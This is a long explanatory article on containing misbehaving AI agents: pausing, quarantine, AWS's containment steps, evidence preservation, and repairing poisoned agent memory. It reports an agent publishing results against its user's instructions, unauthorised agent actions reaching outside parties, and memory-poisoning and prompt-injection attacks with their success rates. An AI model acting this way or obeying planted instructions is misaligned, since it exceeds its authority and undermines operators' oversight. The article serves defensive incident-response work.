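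Pausing an agent saves time only if the review takes less time than redoing the work would. In the earlier example, nine in ten alerts are false and each kill destroys ten hours of work. If the company pauses instead and a reviewer responds within 10 minutes, the nine false alarms cause at most 90 minutes of delay, compared with 90 hours of work to redo. If the reviewer takes 12 hours, the delay rises to 108 hours, and the company would have lost less time by killing each agent and starting again. This comparison favors killing, because it assumes that a replacement can start immediately and repeat the work safely.

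A slow review also prolongs any damage the agent has already done. The migration company's database stays half converted throughout the pause, and its customers would notice no difference between a paused agent and a terminated one.

Frequent alerts can also overload reviewers. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of tool calls and an agent makes 500 calls in a run, each run stops about five times. At 10 minutes per review, 100 such runs need more than 83 hours of a reviewer's time. The company can hire more reviewers, make the monitor less sensitive or accept long waits. Tired reviewers may start approving everything, which removes the protection but keeps the delay. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people who check it. OpenAI's guidance for cyber-security work is to fail closed, blocking the action if its review times out,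 so that an overloaded reviewer does not let a risky action through by default.

Pausing an agent also helps little if its saved state is causing the problem. If the migration agent misbehaves because it read a malicious instruction on a web page, its transcript and any faithful copy contain that instruction, so resuming the agent unchanged exposes it to the instruction again. A corrupted note in its long-term memory has the same effect.

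The operator can try to repair the state first. LangGraph lets a person edit parts of it during a pause, but the person has to find everything the bad instruction affected, including the agent's later plans. The operator can also go back to a checkpoint from before the instruction arrived, but the agent's records may then no longer match the files they describe. Wu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. If the operator then restores the old files and leaves the scan result in place, the agent may release the malware as verified software.

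## Cutting off tools and networks while keeping the state for investigation

If the migration agent's transcript may contain a malicious instruction, the company should not resume the agent, but deleting it would destroy the best record of what went wrong. Soft quarantine avoids both by cutting off the agent's tools and network access while keeping its state. An operator can restrict access to different degrees, and each restriction leaves different routes open to the agent.

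### Forms of quarantine

The mildest form leaves the agent with read-only tools. The migration agent could still query the database but could not alter the seventh table. The database itself should enforce this, through an account that permits only reading, because a tool named "query" may accept any command, including one that deletes a table. Reading can also send information out. An agent that fetches a web page chooses the address, and it can put a customer's details in that address, where whoever runs the site can read them.

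Removing all tools closes this route, provided that the harness refuses every call. Deleting the tools from the list in the prompt isn't enough, since the model may still request one that appears earlier in the transcript. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes a component of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that holds high-risk calls until a person authorises them. If every call were held this way, the agent could only produce text. Text can still cause harm if another agent reads it and follows its instructions. Scripts that the agent launched earlier also keep running.

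Revoking an agent's credentials takes effect at the systems that accept them, so it also cuts off access for background scripts and other machines that use the same credentials. The agent can still use anything that doesn't require credentials, including local files and public websites. As with killing the agent, open connections and cached permissions may outlast the revocation.

Blocking network traffic leaves the agent free to read, change and delete local files, possibly including its own logs. It also doesn't stop a helper that the agent started on another machine. NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises a May 2026 NIST workshop where, according to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating one host may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and services. The report therefore calls for more work on containment that follows the agent's permissions wherever it uses them.

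Most agents also reach their model over the network, so blocking all traffic stops the harness from receiving model output. An operator who wants the model to keep running has to allow traffic to the model provider. Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, and an agent could use these tools to get around the block unless the operator turns them off.

Saving a frozen copy of an agent does not restrict the original, which keeps running until somebody stops it. The copy may also contain working credentials and customer data, and starting it with network access will create a second misbehaving agent.

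| Form | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Changes made through the agent's tools | Reading, and leaking data through web addresses |
| No tools | New actions | Text output, and scripts already running |
| Revoked credentials | Access to systems that check the credentials | Local work, public websites, open connections and other keys |
| Blocked network | Contact between that machine and outside systems | Local files and programs, and helpers on other machines |
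| Frozen copy | Nothing by itself | Everything the original could do |

These forms work best together. For the migration agent, the company could revoke the database and email credentials, block all network traffic except to the model provider, and set the harness to reject all tool calls. The agent would then have no obvious way to act, although any script it had already launched could still change local files.

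### Watching the agent or freezing it

Once the agent has lost its access, investigators can leave the model running and see what it requests next. An agent that made a simple mistake will probably retry its table change and report the error. One following an attacker's instructions may try to send data to an unfamiliar address, which the company can block everywhere and search for in its logs.

Investigators can also question the agent, for example about which keys it created or why it emailed customers. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, it answers from the transcript, which the investigators can read themselves. Its answer may direct them to a passage they missed, or it may be a plausible invention. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. If the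 agent lists three keys, the company should look for those three and then check the key-issuing system's records for any others.

Letting the agent run can also destroy evidence. The agent may delete local files, and in a harness that shortens long transcripts, as Codex does, long questioning could remove the exchange investigators need. The agent's output may also be dangerous to the software that reads it. The October practices advise treating model output as a possible carrier of exploits aimed at the monitors, according to National Law Review. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition, warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence, and suggests running such tools in isolated environments.

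A company that can copy the agent's full state can freeze the original, leave one copy untouched and run another in isolation with simulated tools. Investigators can then ask the same question ten times from the same starting point and compare the answers. The running copy may behave differently from the original, because simulated tools won't return exactly the same results as real ones and a capable model may detect the difference.

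If investigators have no copy of the agent's state, freezing the agent is the safer default, since a frozen agent cannot damage the evidence. Watching a live agent makes sense when investigators urgently need to know what else it can access and are confident that they have closed its routes to the outside.

### The AWS sequence

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* sets out a quarantine that starts automatically. The company first measures each agent's normal behaviour, such as how much email a support agent sends or how many commands a coding agent runs. When a measurement departs far enough from normal, a rule triggers a containment program, which takes three steps:

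1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's current memory, active sessions and pending operations to S3, AWS's file storage service.
2. It attaches a deny-all policy to the agent's role, which is the identity under which the agent uses AWS services. The role itself stays in place.
3. It broadcasts a quarantine event to the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback.

The snapshot saves information that might otherwise be lost with the agent. AWS does not specify whether "memory" means the machine's working memory or the notes an agent stores for later, so a company should save both. For the migration agent, the pending operations would include any table change it had requested but not completed, so the database team would know where to look first. The company should also store the snapshot where the agent can't alter it, because the agent still has its credentials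 at this point.

A deny-all policy removes the agent's access without deleting its identity. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, and it also applies to temporary credentials already issued for the role. Deleting the role would also end the access, but investigators could no longer directly see what the role permitted.

The policy covers only requests to AWS. If the migration agent logs in to its database with a password, or sends email through another company, somebody has to revoke those credentials separately. AWS also lists stopping the agent's process but leaving its credentials valid as a common mistake. A person or an automatic recovery system could then restart the agent with the same permissions.

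The quarantine event protects the company's other systems. Without it, an order-processing program that is waiting for the migration agent to finish a table could fail or keep retrying. After receiving the event, the program can take a safer path, such as queuing new orders for staff. AWS recommends testing the isolation, fallbacks and evidence capture every quarter.

AWS aims to isolate an agent within minutes of detecting a problem, which is much faster than a manual process that can take hours. But an agent that makes one call every 2 seconds still makes 150 calls in five minutes.

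### Copying first or stopping first

AWS considers it a mistake to quarantine an agent before saving its state, and CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. CoSAI's containment measures for systems with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase the evidence if the responder had skipped the copies. The NHIMG training page instead puts cutting the agent's access before freezing the evidence. The October practices call for shutting down affected runs automatically, which may leave little time to make a copy.

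Copying an agent's state before stopping it matters more for some methods of stopping than for others. A forced kill immediately erases the process's working memory. Revoking credentials leaves that memory intact. The agent's next calls fail, and the failures appear in its transcript. Some harnesses exit after repeated errors, and some sandboxes delete their files on exit, so the state should be copied soon after the credentials are revoked. Even so, revoking credentials first usually loses much less evidence than killing the process first.

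Where the platform allows it, the best order is to freeze the agent, copy its state, revoke its credentials and then notify other systems. The agent can't act during the copying, and nothing in its memory is lost. AWS's sequence has no freeze, so an agent could keep working until the second step. At the speed E2B gives for pausing a sandbox, copying 8 gibibytes would take about 32 seconds, long enough for 16 calls at one every 2 seconds. In that time, an agent that sends 1,000 customer records to a stranger with each call would leak 16,000 records, while one that renames a file with each call would rename 16 files.

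On platforms that can't freeze an agent, the company should stop the agent before copying its state if it could do serious and irreversible harm during the copying, or if it is deleting evidence. Stopping first is also reasonable if the important records are already stored outside the agent, as the session log is in Anthropic's hosted service.

Copying the state first makes more sense when the agent is idle, when its actions are slow and easy to undo, or when investigators are likely to need something that exists only in working memory, such as an encryption key the agent generated. Few people will have time to work out the order during an alert, so the company can decide it in advance for each agent, based on that agent's permissions, and write it into the containment program.

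### The October guide and its evidence list

The October practices come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a guide that NIST published with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the term in official communications. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

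The guide defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The definition covers only measures, explicit or implicit, that set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

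OpenAI's long-running model seems to meet this definition because it published results on GitHub against its user's instructions. The guide treats actions prompted by a malicious instruction on a web page as instructed, so the migration agent would not meet the definition if it was obeying one. Responders have to preserve the evidence before they can tell whether the definition applies.

The fifth practice covers that evidence. According to National Law Review's summary, the organisation should keep as much as the investigation needs of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and intermediate checkpoints, the environments the agents worked in, the logs from the network and the sandbox, and any tool calls or other actions that the controls rejected. It should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and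 its reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working out what to do. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The summary gives no reason for using a different family, but one likely benefit is a lower chance of repeating the same error.

A company that rents its model from a provider can't save the weights. It can record the exact model version and settings, but the provider may hold other records that investigators need. Participants in NIST's May workshop therefore asked for contracts that give customers audit rights and require vendors to supply evidence.

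### What each intervention preserves

Gruber and Hilgert show what an agent leaves on disk. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions and saved an image of the disk after each one. Comparing consecutive images showed which files each action had created or changed.

The OpenClaw agent kept most of its data in one hidden folder in the user's home directory: session transcripts, long-term memory, credentials, and scheduled jobs with logs of their runs. The transcripts were the richest source because they combined conversations with reasoning traces and tool calls. OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to the machine's temporary folder, which many Linux systems empty on restart, so rebooting the machine may erase the runtime logs. Anyone who copies the main folder also copies the agent's credentials, which is another reason to revoke them.

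Saving the transcript doesn't guarantee a record of the reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that investigators can't, in general, reliably reconstruct an agent's reasoning from checkpoints alone. Different reasoning could lead to the same saved state. The migration agent might have skipped a table because it judged the table unsafe to change or because it misread the plan, and the database would look the same. If the harness doesn't save the reasoning when the model produces it, investigators may not be able to recover it from a later snapshot. Even a saved trace is only text the model generated, so investigators should compare it with what the agent did.

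Rejected tool calls are easy to lose because a developer may see no need to log a call that the gateway blocked before it could do harm. But an investigator can learn much more about an agent from 50 blocked attempts to open the payroll database than from its few successful calls. If the gateway discards the records of those attempts, pausing the agent or taking a snapshot of its machine may not recover them.

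The environment includes the agent's files, installed software and network settings. The October guide recommends single-use infrastructure, which an operator discards after one task so that an agent can't leave anything behind for the next. This also destroys the environment unless somebody copies it first. A company faces the same conflict between removing a threat and keeping evidence when it rebuilds a compromised machine.

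| Evidence | Forced kill | Pause | Access removed, model running | Memory reset or rebuilt machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and saved reasoning | Survive if stored outside the process | Survive | Survive at first, but the harness may shorten them | Lost unless somebody copied them |
| Rejected calls | Survive if logged | Survive if logged | Survive if logged, and new ones add to them | Survive only in logs kept elsewhere |
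| Working memory | Lost | Survives until a restart, or longer in a snapshot | Keeps changing | Lost on a rebuild |
| Files and settings | Survive if the sandbox does | Survive if the machine does | The agent may alter them | Lost on a rebuild unless somebody copied them |
| Model version | Survives if recorded | Survives if recorded | Survives if recorded | Survives if recorded elsewhere |
| Logs on other systems | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

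Evidence can also limit how much a company has to shut down. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations may suspend far more systems than necessary if they cannot establish the scope of an incident. If the migration company can show that only one agent read the malicious web page, it can leave the others running.

### Why a rerun may not repeat the incident

An engineer investigating an ordinary program can often rerun it with the same input and watch the fault recur. This may not work with an agent. Participants in the workshop behind NIST's report raised the difficulty that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. The report collects their experience and recommendations and does not measure how often a rerun fails to reproduce a fault, but the causes are easy to identify.

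A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A small difference early in a run can lead the model to a different tool call, which returns a different result and changes every later prompt. If a rerun has a 98% chance of matching the original at each step, its chance of matching throughout a 40-step run is 0.98^40, or about 45%. For a 500-step run, it is about 0.004%.

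Even with the randomness removed from the model's choices, a rerun could still differ from the original because the world around the model also changes. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the model, the environment and the developing context jointly determine which tools an agent uses, so identical inputs may leave different traces. The web page that misled the migration agent may have vanished, and six of the ten tables now have a new structure. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation for a system that records agent runs, adds that providers change hosted models and request routing without notice, so a customer who repeats yesterday's request may be using a different model.

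A rerun without an incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 reruns. OpenAI's replays of its long-running model had the same weakness.

Investigators can still replay the incident if the harness saved every model output and tool result. They feed the saved outputs to the harness in order, without calling the model again, and see each action in its context. This reconstructs what the agent did but does not test whether it would do it again. CoSAI recommends keeping the raw outputs because the model may never generate them again. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks on agents, treats reproducing an incident and documenting it for legal purposes as separate goals. It proposes recording every read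 from and write to the agent's memory, along with the agent's tool use and any work it delegates. With those records, an investigator could trace a bad decision back to a note the agent had stored weeks before.

MeriTalk quotes the workshop report as concluding that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and is considering changes to its log management guide, but has set no deadlines.

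### Logs that the agent did not write

An investigator needs some evidence that the agent could not have altered. *NovaFabric* notes that a tampered log can look exactly like a genuine one. A common defence is to add to each log entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. This doesn't help if the agent can also recompute all the later fingerprints, so the company should keep the log, or at least its latest fingerprint, where the agent can't reach it.

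The systems an agent uses keep their own records. The mail server can show which of the migration agent's 40 emails it accepted, and the database can show which tables were changed and by which account. These logs remain after the agent is killed, and a false entry in its transcript doesn't alter them.

The TechRadar article criticises the October guide for neglecting this kind of evidence. The guide names four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, access grants and tokens an agent uses to enter other systems. An agent with a valid token can read a customer database through an ordinary encrypted connection, and a network monitor may detect nothing unusual. The database's own access log would show the account and could show which records it read.

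The article's author has a commercial interest in how companies monitor this layer, as a co-founder and the chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga. The omission also looks less serious alongside the agencies' other advice. ExecutiveGov reports that the guide cites a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, and that its response practices include revoking any credentials the agent accessed. CyberScoop reports that the agencies' separate guidance on agentic AI recommends a verified identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. The article is still right that the list of monitoring layers is incomplete, and a company that used it as a checklist could miss the clearest record of what an agent did in other systems.

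The gap matters most to outside organisations that an agent breaks into. According to a TechRadar article, four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. A victim cannot see the agent's transcript unless the laboratory shares it, so it may have only its own access logs.

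Those logs may have expired before anyone asks for them. The article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one. A company that keeps logs for 90 days, which the author calls typical, would have had six days left to save the evidence in the first case and would already have lost it in the second. US federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). EU law sets a six-month minimum for the logs it requires, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

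A log that survives may still be of little use. CISA's guidance warns that entries may lack important details, have unreliable timestamps or exist only as summaries. Timestamps are harder to reconcile when an agent works across several machines, since their clocks may not match. The guidance also treats AI output as derived data, so a model's summary of an incident can't replace the original log.

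Keeping complete records for longer creates a privacy risk, because prompts and tool results often contain personal data. The migration agent's transcript might include the names and addresses of the 40 customers it emailed. Participants in the NIST workshop raised this conflict without resolving it. National Law Review suggests that companies reconcile the October guide's evidence list with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. Otherwise, a routine deletion job might erase the transcript during the investigation.

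## How stateless and stateful agents differ under containment

The migration agent's note will outlast its session because it is in a separate store, whereas an agent with no such store would start every session without any saved state. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on where an agent's state is stored and who controls it.

Containment needs a finer distinction than the usual one between stateless agents, which retain nothing between requests and must be sent everything each time, and stateful agents, whose later behaviour depends on stored state. For example, a chat can be stateless for the company that runs the model while the customer's own program stores months of conversation and sends it back with every message. *MI9* offers a finer scale, from 0 for no memory between interactions, through 1 for memory within one session and 2 for persistent memory, to 3 for layered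 memory that the agent consolidates and prunes. The score feeds into a risk index that determines how closely the framework monitors an agent. But the scale measures only how long state lasts, not who holds it. A transcript on a customer's laptop and a session on a provider's server would both score 1, although the provider can delete only the session on its server.

### A stateless model inside a stateful agent

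A model that remembers nothing can still make an agent that remembers a great deal, because the harness does the remembering. For the migration agent's note, it works like this:

1. During the first session, the model requests a tool call that writes a note to a file, and the harness carries it out.
2. The session ends and the harness's process exits.
3. Days later a new session starts. The harness reads the file and puts the note into the prompt.
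4. The model receives the note as background information and acts on it.

The model's weights are the same in both sessions. Continuity comes only from a file and the harness code that reads it, and killing the first session's process removes neither. Suppose the file contains a note that the legal team has approved emailing customers without review. Nothing in a new session would cast doubt on the note, and swapping in a different model may not help, because it would read the same note.

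*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns that an operator who sees only the final answer may retrain the model when the fault is in the agent's memory, or tighten an output filter when the agent needs stricter control over what it retrieves. One simple check is to run the same task several times with the memory switched off. If the misbehaviour stops, the memory is the first place to look.

### Four cases

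Four cases cover most agents. In the table, the client is the program that sends requests to the model. It may be a customer's app or a server the company runs.

| Case | Where the state lives | Who controls it | Killing | Pausing | Quarantining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | In the request | The sender | Ends the work; actions already taken remain | Little to pause; the sender can try again later | Block the sender and keep the request log |
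| Chat with a resent transcript | In the client | Whoever runs the client | Ends one reply; the client can resend the transcript | The client stops sending, or the provider refuses its requests | Block the client's access and obtain its transcript |
| Session stored on a server | In a database on the server | Whoever runs the server | Ends the current turn; the stored session can continue | Block new turns and keep the session | Lock the session, remove its tools and copy it |
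| Long-term memory, files or scheduled tasks | In several stores | Often several parties, including the agent | Ends the run; notes, files and schedules remain | Halts this session; other sessions can still load the stored state | Remove access, freeze suspect notes and cancel scheduled tasks |

A single request to a model is the easiest case to contain. If a program sends a model an invoice and asks for the total, cancelling the request is all the containment needed. Nothing carries over to the next invoice, so if the same error recurs, the cause is in the input, the standing instructions or the model.

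A chat service may keep none of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the API is stateless by default, so the client resends the full history each time, as Codex does. If the company stops a reply, the client still has everything it needs to try again. It can also edit the history first, because Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier turns themselves. A customer whose browser holds the transcript could delete the exchange that triggered an alert, or insert a line in which the agent promised a refund, so a company that needs a reliable transcript has to keep its own copy. To stop such a conversation, the company has to refuse that client's requests, and the client could still take the text to another provider.

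Pausing this kind of chat takes almost no effort, since no machine is holding a session open. Investigating it may be harder. An example in OpenAI's *Conversation state* turns off storage at OpenAI and requests the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the client saves and sends back with the next message. An investigator who obtained the client's copy would have the reasoning but presumably couldn't read it.

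When the session is stored on a server, killing the client leaves it intact, and the server's retention rules determine how long it can be resumed. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores conversations as threads. A thread expires 5 minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If a review took 10 minutes, the thread would expire first, and the operator could resume the conversation only from its own copy. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default but exempts conversation objects from that limit. If an operator only kills the client, a program with the right ID and a valid key may be able to resume a conversation stored in one of these objects months later. Deleting the server's copy doesn't always end the conversation either, because a client that has kept the transcript can send the full context again, as OpenAI advises developers to do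 when the server cannot find an earlier response.

An agent with long-term memory, files or scheduled tasks is the hardest to contain, because no single intervention covers all of these. Even if a killed run does not restart automatically, a scheduled task can start a new session. Pausing one session does not stop other sessions from loading the same saved note. Revoking credentials affects every session that uses them, but the note remains available.

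*MI9* warns that killing an agent can also corrupt its stored state. If the kill interrupts the harness while it is rewriting a memory file, the next session may load an incomplete file.

### One agent's tools, counted from the inside

*Reachability, Not Observation*, a September 2026 preprint by Yoshiaki Takashita of Waseda University, tries to count the ways an agent's state can outlive a reset. It argues more broadly that a defender who inspects a system at one moment sees only the connections open at that moment. In a simulated network of 16,384 nodes whose links switch on in rotation, an inspector would find no link between the two halves 93% of the time, yet keeping them apart permanently would require blocking 8,192 links. An idle agent can likewise look disconnected while it still has ways to reconnect.

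This commercial coding agent runs in its provider's hosted environment. Between activations, the harness discards the agent's working context and rebuilds it from a summary and whatever the agent saved elsewhere. Takashita asked the agent to list every tool it had in one session and classify what each could do. Only 43 of the 143 tools were visible at the start, and the other 100 appeared after the agent searched for more.

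The 66 tools whose effects survive a reset work through six channels: committing changes to a code repository, changing an outside service, publishing, messaging a person, scheduling a future activation and starting another agent. A planted instruction could pass through any of them. For example, the agent might write it into a project's documentation and read it again the next day, or send it to a colleague whose reply quotes it. Scheduling is the most direct channel, because the agent can schedule its own activation with a message to itself.

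The preprint's main finding for containment is that removing every network tool closes none of the six channels. Each channel still has other tools even if the operator also removes the shell, a general tool for running commands. The preprint's counts vary slightly, but the differences don't change this result. The text mentions 6 network tools, while a table lists 7 because it includes the shell. The text gives 5 scheduling tools and the persistence table only 4, probably because that table counts each tool once, under its most lasting effect. The text also refers to ten classes of effect, while the table has eleven labels, one of them for plain reading. The persistence table's rows add up to 143 tools, 66 of them persistent.

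However, this finding covers only tools that the agent labelled as reaching the network, and removing those tools is different from blocking the traffic. Publishing a page or changing an outside service normally requires a network connection somewhere, so a complete block would probably close several of the channels. It would still miss any tools that run on the provider's servers. Takashita did not test an actual block or reset.

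The same tables show that removing tools by name can leave a channel open. If the operator removed every tool labelled as changing the repository but left the shell, the agent could still change the repository through the shell. The other five channels would close because they require credentials that the shell did not have. This is a reason to withdraw the credentials for each channel as well as deleting entries from a tool list.

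The inventory covers only one session and is one agent's reading of its own tool descriptions. It omits the permission system that may block individual calls. Its labels also depend on the environment. For example, it treats file writes as lasting only for the session, which may be right for a disposable sandbox but would be wrong for an assistant such as OpenClaw, which keeps its memory in a folder on the user's machine. The six channels are more useful as a checklist for other agents than the count of 66 is as an estimate.

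Closing all six channels would prevent the agent from carrying anything forward, but it would also stop most of its useful work. A coding agent is of little use if it can't commit code or report to anyone. That may be acceptable for a few hours during an incident. In normal operation, the operator has to leave most of the channels open and control what passes through them.

### How a bad note survives

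A note in memory can be false because the agent made a mistake or because an attacker planted it. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker puts a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June, into a PDF about a new supplier. The agent reviews the PDF in May and stores the payment details as a supplier preference, without the expiry date. On 13 July it processes an invoice, recalls the preference and sends the money to an obsolete account. The user who submitted the invoice did nothing wrong, and the session in which the agent read the PDF ended weeks earlier.

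The benchmark contains 310 such cases. Chen and colleagues ran each on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The planted content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 59.6% of those the agent later recalled it, acted on it and caused the harm the case was testing for. The overall success rate was therefore about 50%. These figures apply only once malicious content has reached the agent, so they don't measure how often attacks happen. A model judged most outcomes, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators in about 91% of a sample of 500.

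The researchers also tested repair by asking the agent in general terms to clean up its memory, without identifying the planted content. They counted a repair as successful only if the bad content was gone or harmless and every required good memory survived. This worked in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. An operator who knows which note is bad should do better, but asking an agent to clean its own memory and assuming that it has is risky.

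Whether an agent notices a false note in its memory depends partly on what else it can see. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered entries in an agent's working memory by hand while it answered research questions. When they changed the plan just after the agent had recorded it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often caught the error, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. Once a reset had cleared the conversation, the agent never recovered. The researchers call such corruption undetectable in principle. That is too strong, because an agent could still find the mistake if it had a reason to look up the original source again.

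Killing an agent and starting a new session gets rid of a malicious instruction that exists only in the old transcript. If the bad text is in long-term memory, the new session keeps it but loses any evidence in the transcript that contradicts it. The migration agent's old transcript, for example, might contain a message from the legal team refusing approval, while the new session would have only the saved note claiming that the team had agreed.

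### Why deleting the note may not be enough

Deleting a bad note removes the misinformation but leaves the agent without the correct information. *StateWise* (2026) compared 150 tasks in which one memory record was correct, corrupted or missing. Agents scored 80.7% for task completion with the correct record and 45.3% with the record removed, which was only modestly better than with the corrupted one. Removal also reduced unsafe actions, so it is a reasonable emergency measure, but the agent will probably do its job badly until somebody supplies the correct information.

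The error may also exist in more than one memory, so deleting one can leave others that repeat it. In a single worked example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had to name a button on a web page. It had the wrong label in three memories: the raw record of the page, an observation based on that record and a short stored answer based on the observation. Methods that only deleted bad memories, or reset the memory completely, led to new wrong answers because the agent no longer had the information it needed. The method that worked deleted all three faulty memories, kept the good ones and replayed the relevant steps to produce corrected replacements.

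These later copies are derived state, meaning anything the agent produced by using an earlier item. The migration agent might mention the legal team's supposed approval in a weekly summary, then save a skill (a reusable procedure) that emails customers in future migrations without asking anyone. The skill needn't refer to the note, so a search of the memory for the note's wording could miss it, and deleting the note would leave the skill working. The survey of self-evolving agents lists an attack called SkillJack in which a skill survives the deletion of the record it came from.

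In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected items in agents' memories, or changed the tools used by their stored procedures. They then measured how much information derived from the old versions remained in use across six existing memory systems. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and more than 92% of its later actions used information that was no longer valid.

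Their own method needs a record of which items the agent used to produce each new one. With that record, repair takes four steps:

1. Follow the links from the bad item to everything derived from it.
2. Withdraw all of it from use before repairing anything.
3. Rebuild the items that the remaining valid information can support.
4. Return a rebuilt item to use only if it passes a check and the rebuilt items it depends on have passed too.

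Rebuilding everything may cost too much, so step 3 can repair only some items. Each possible repair has a value w and a cost c, and the method chooses the set with the largest total of w − λc, where λ is the weight given to cost. It can choose a repair only if it also chooses any other repairs that one depends on. Selective repair restored at least 90% as many items as attempting every repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

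With this method, no affected item remained available, because step 2 withdraws everything that the record links to the bad item and the experiments assumed a complete record. If the harness never recorded that the migration agent had relied on its note when it wrote the skill, the skill would stay in use.

The method also fails to restore much of what it withdraws. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% of the potentially repairable items in one set of tests and 5.1% in another. After a correction, which supplies a replacement for the bad item, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. So if the operator can replace the false note with a true one, that will usually save more of the agent's accumulated work than deleting it.

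### Freezing before repairing

For these reasons, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends freezing suspect state so that the agent can no longer load it, and recording where it came from, before deleting it. The company can then restore the note if the suspicion proves wrong. If it proves right, investigators still have the text and the links they need to find whatever the agent derived from it.

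Freezing the stored copy doesn't remove the note from sessions that have already loaded it. Those sessions have the text in their transcripts and can write it back to memory under a different heading. The company should pause or end them first, or at least block them from writing to the store. It also has to check scheduled tasks, whose wake-up messages may contain the same claim, and any other agents that share the store.

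A milder option is to let the agent read a note but not treat it as permission. The survey describes a test called AuthMem-Bench in which each stored memory carries a label recording how much authority its source had. When the system checked these labels before acting, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, and success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. With such a label, the migration agent could still see the claim about the legal team, but the harness would block any emails based on it. The label has to exist before the incident, though, and it doesn't correct anything the agent derived from the note earlier.

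Some bad notes are hard to separate from good ones. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, reports a test of methods for removing 30 planted malicious entries of five kinds. Each method's score was the harmonic mean of the share of bad content removed and the share of useful content kept, multiplied by a measure of how well the bad content stayed out. The harmonic mean is zero if either share is zero, so a method that does nothing and one that wipes the whole memory both score zero.

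A set of detectors that look for signs of attack in the text scored only 0.036, because a plausible false statement contains no such signs. Recording where each entry came from and keeping earlier versions to restore worked better. But no automatic method that preserved the surrounding memory could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. If the migration agent's note contained both the correct database address and the false approval, somebody would have to rewrite it by hand, or the company could restore a copy from before the note existed, if it could identify a clean one.

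Few studies have tested whether repairs of derived state last. The survey compares 12 groups of safety benchmarks and finds none that directly tests whether a system has restored its earlier state or fully removed a harmful influence. Two groups partly test restoration, and two partly test removal. These benchmarks are a selection and aren't presented as representative of the whole field. The gap is easy to explain, because a repair has to hold everywhere the bad information might return, while one success is enough to show that an attack works.

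The survey therefore argues that a company should limit its claims to what it found and tested. After repairing the migration agent's memory, the company could report that it had corrected the note, the weekly summary and the skill, but had no access to the copies in customers' inboxes. A week without incident would add little reassurance, because an undiscovered copy of the false approval would have no effect until the agent next had to email customers.

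## Undoing what an agent has done

Correcting the migration agent's note protects later sessions, but six tables are still in the new format and 40 customers still have the emails they received. If an engineer proposes rolling the agent back, colleagues could take that to mean any of three operations.

| Rollback | What it returns to an earlier condition | What it leaves as it was in the migration |
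|---|---|---|
| Rewinding the session | The agent's transcript and plan | Scripts on disk, the six altered tables, the emails |
| Restoring the workspace | Files and programs in the agent's sandbox | A transcript that describes later work, the tables, the emails |
| Reversing effects on outside systems | The tables, if the company has the old data | A transcript and scripts that treat the tables as converted, the emails |

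Each can succeed while the others fail. If the company rewinds the session to step 1, the agent starts again on a database with six tables already converted. If the company restores the tables but resumes the session unchanged, the agent skips those six and moves on to the seventh.

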